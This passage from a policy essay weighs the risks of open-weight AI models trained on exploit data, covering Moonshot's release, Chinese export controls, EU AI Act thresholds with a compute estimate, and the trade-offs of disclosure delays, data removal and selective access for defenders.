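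Comparing models by ability also leaves out differences in access. A closed model that has been public for three months still refuses some requests, and its developer can withdraw it, so an open model with slightly less ability may be more useful to an attacker. The AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models even while those models were less capable than closed ones.

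Moonshot can reply that its release changed little, because an open model from DeepSeek had already scored higher on Moonshot's own exploit test. That is a reasonable defence of one release, but if every developer uses it, each can justify matching the others, and attackers get more capable models without any developer taking a large step. Maier notes that outsiders also can't check the comparison, because the benchmark is private. Critics can still hold Moonshot to the comparison as a specific, voluntary standard.

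### Chinese and European law

China proposed its own restrictions in October 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

Export controls apply to what crosses the border, so they don't stop a company in China from training a model on exploits. They could affect whether the company may publish the model's weights worldwide. But a separate AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), describes an exemption for technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simpler licensing for open-source exports. Most public exploits and patches would probably be exempt.

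Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. A developer that trained on public code might therefore list GitHub, but readers wouldn't learn how many exploits were in the training data. The requirement grew mainly out of concerns about copyright, for which knowing the source is often enough.

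Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists offensive hacking among the risks they should assess. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

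$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the one the RedSage team started from, this gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}$$

or about a sixth of the threshold. Continued pretraining on a few billion tokens of security text barely changes the total. A small model that somebody trained specifically on exploits would therefore escape the presumption, although the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold. That may be acceptable, since the strongest evidence of dangerous hacking ability comes from very large models. The Act also places no duty on a person who only publishes a dataset.

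### Proposals and their costs to defenders

One way to reduce the risk is to delay publishing technical details so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has done this since 2021. If a vendor fixes a flaw within 90 days, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. This can also delay detection rules. Among the CVEs that Shoaib and colleagues checked, most rules appeared only after a public exploit. If analysts were waiting for the exploit, a 30-day delay could postpone the rule by as much. The delay also can't hide what the patch itself reveals, and current models can read patches quickly.

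Moonshot has removed security data from an open-weight model, and researchers such as O'Brien and colleagues support doing so. The effect on defenders is hard to estimate because nobody has published a comparison of how well K3.1 Pro repairs code with and without the removal. Any loss would fall on the defenders who most need private models. ShayBenMoshe proposed giving professionals specialised models, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a professional.

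Anthropic has tried that kind of selection with Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before the public had a model that strong. A head start is valuable when patching takes months. But selected organisations tend to be large, and the maintainer of a small open-source library may hear about a flaw only when somebody reports or exploits it. François and colleagues would rather build shared, open safety tools that anyone can adopt, though attackers can study these tools too, and someone has to pay to maintain them.

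Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report, as Moonshot did, hacking scores for model versions trained with and without security data. This would take nothing away from defenders, but developers would have to pay for an extra training run and might resist revealing how they train. Governments could then base limits on measurements instead of guesses about which data matters.

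The NCSC puts most of its effort into defences that don't depend on anyone's training data. It says that ordinary good practice, including patching promptly and strictly controlling access, would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This advice would hold whether attackers' models learned from exploits or from ordinary code. But patching quickly carries its own risks. Johnson reports that a recent series of US outages seems to have come partly from organisations rushing to install patches for flaws that AI had found.
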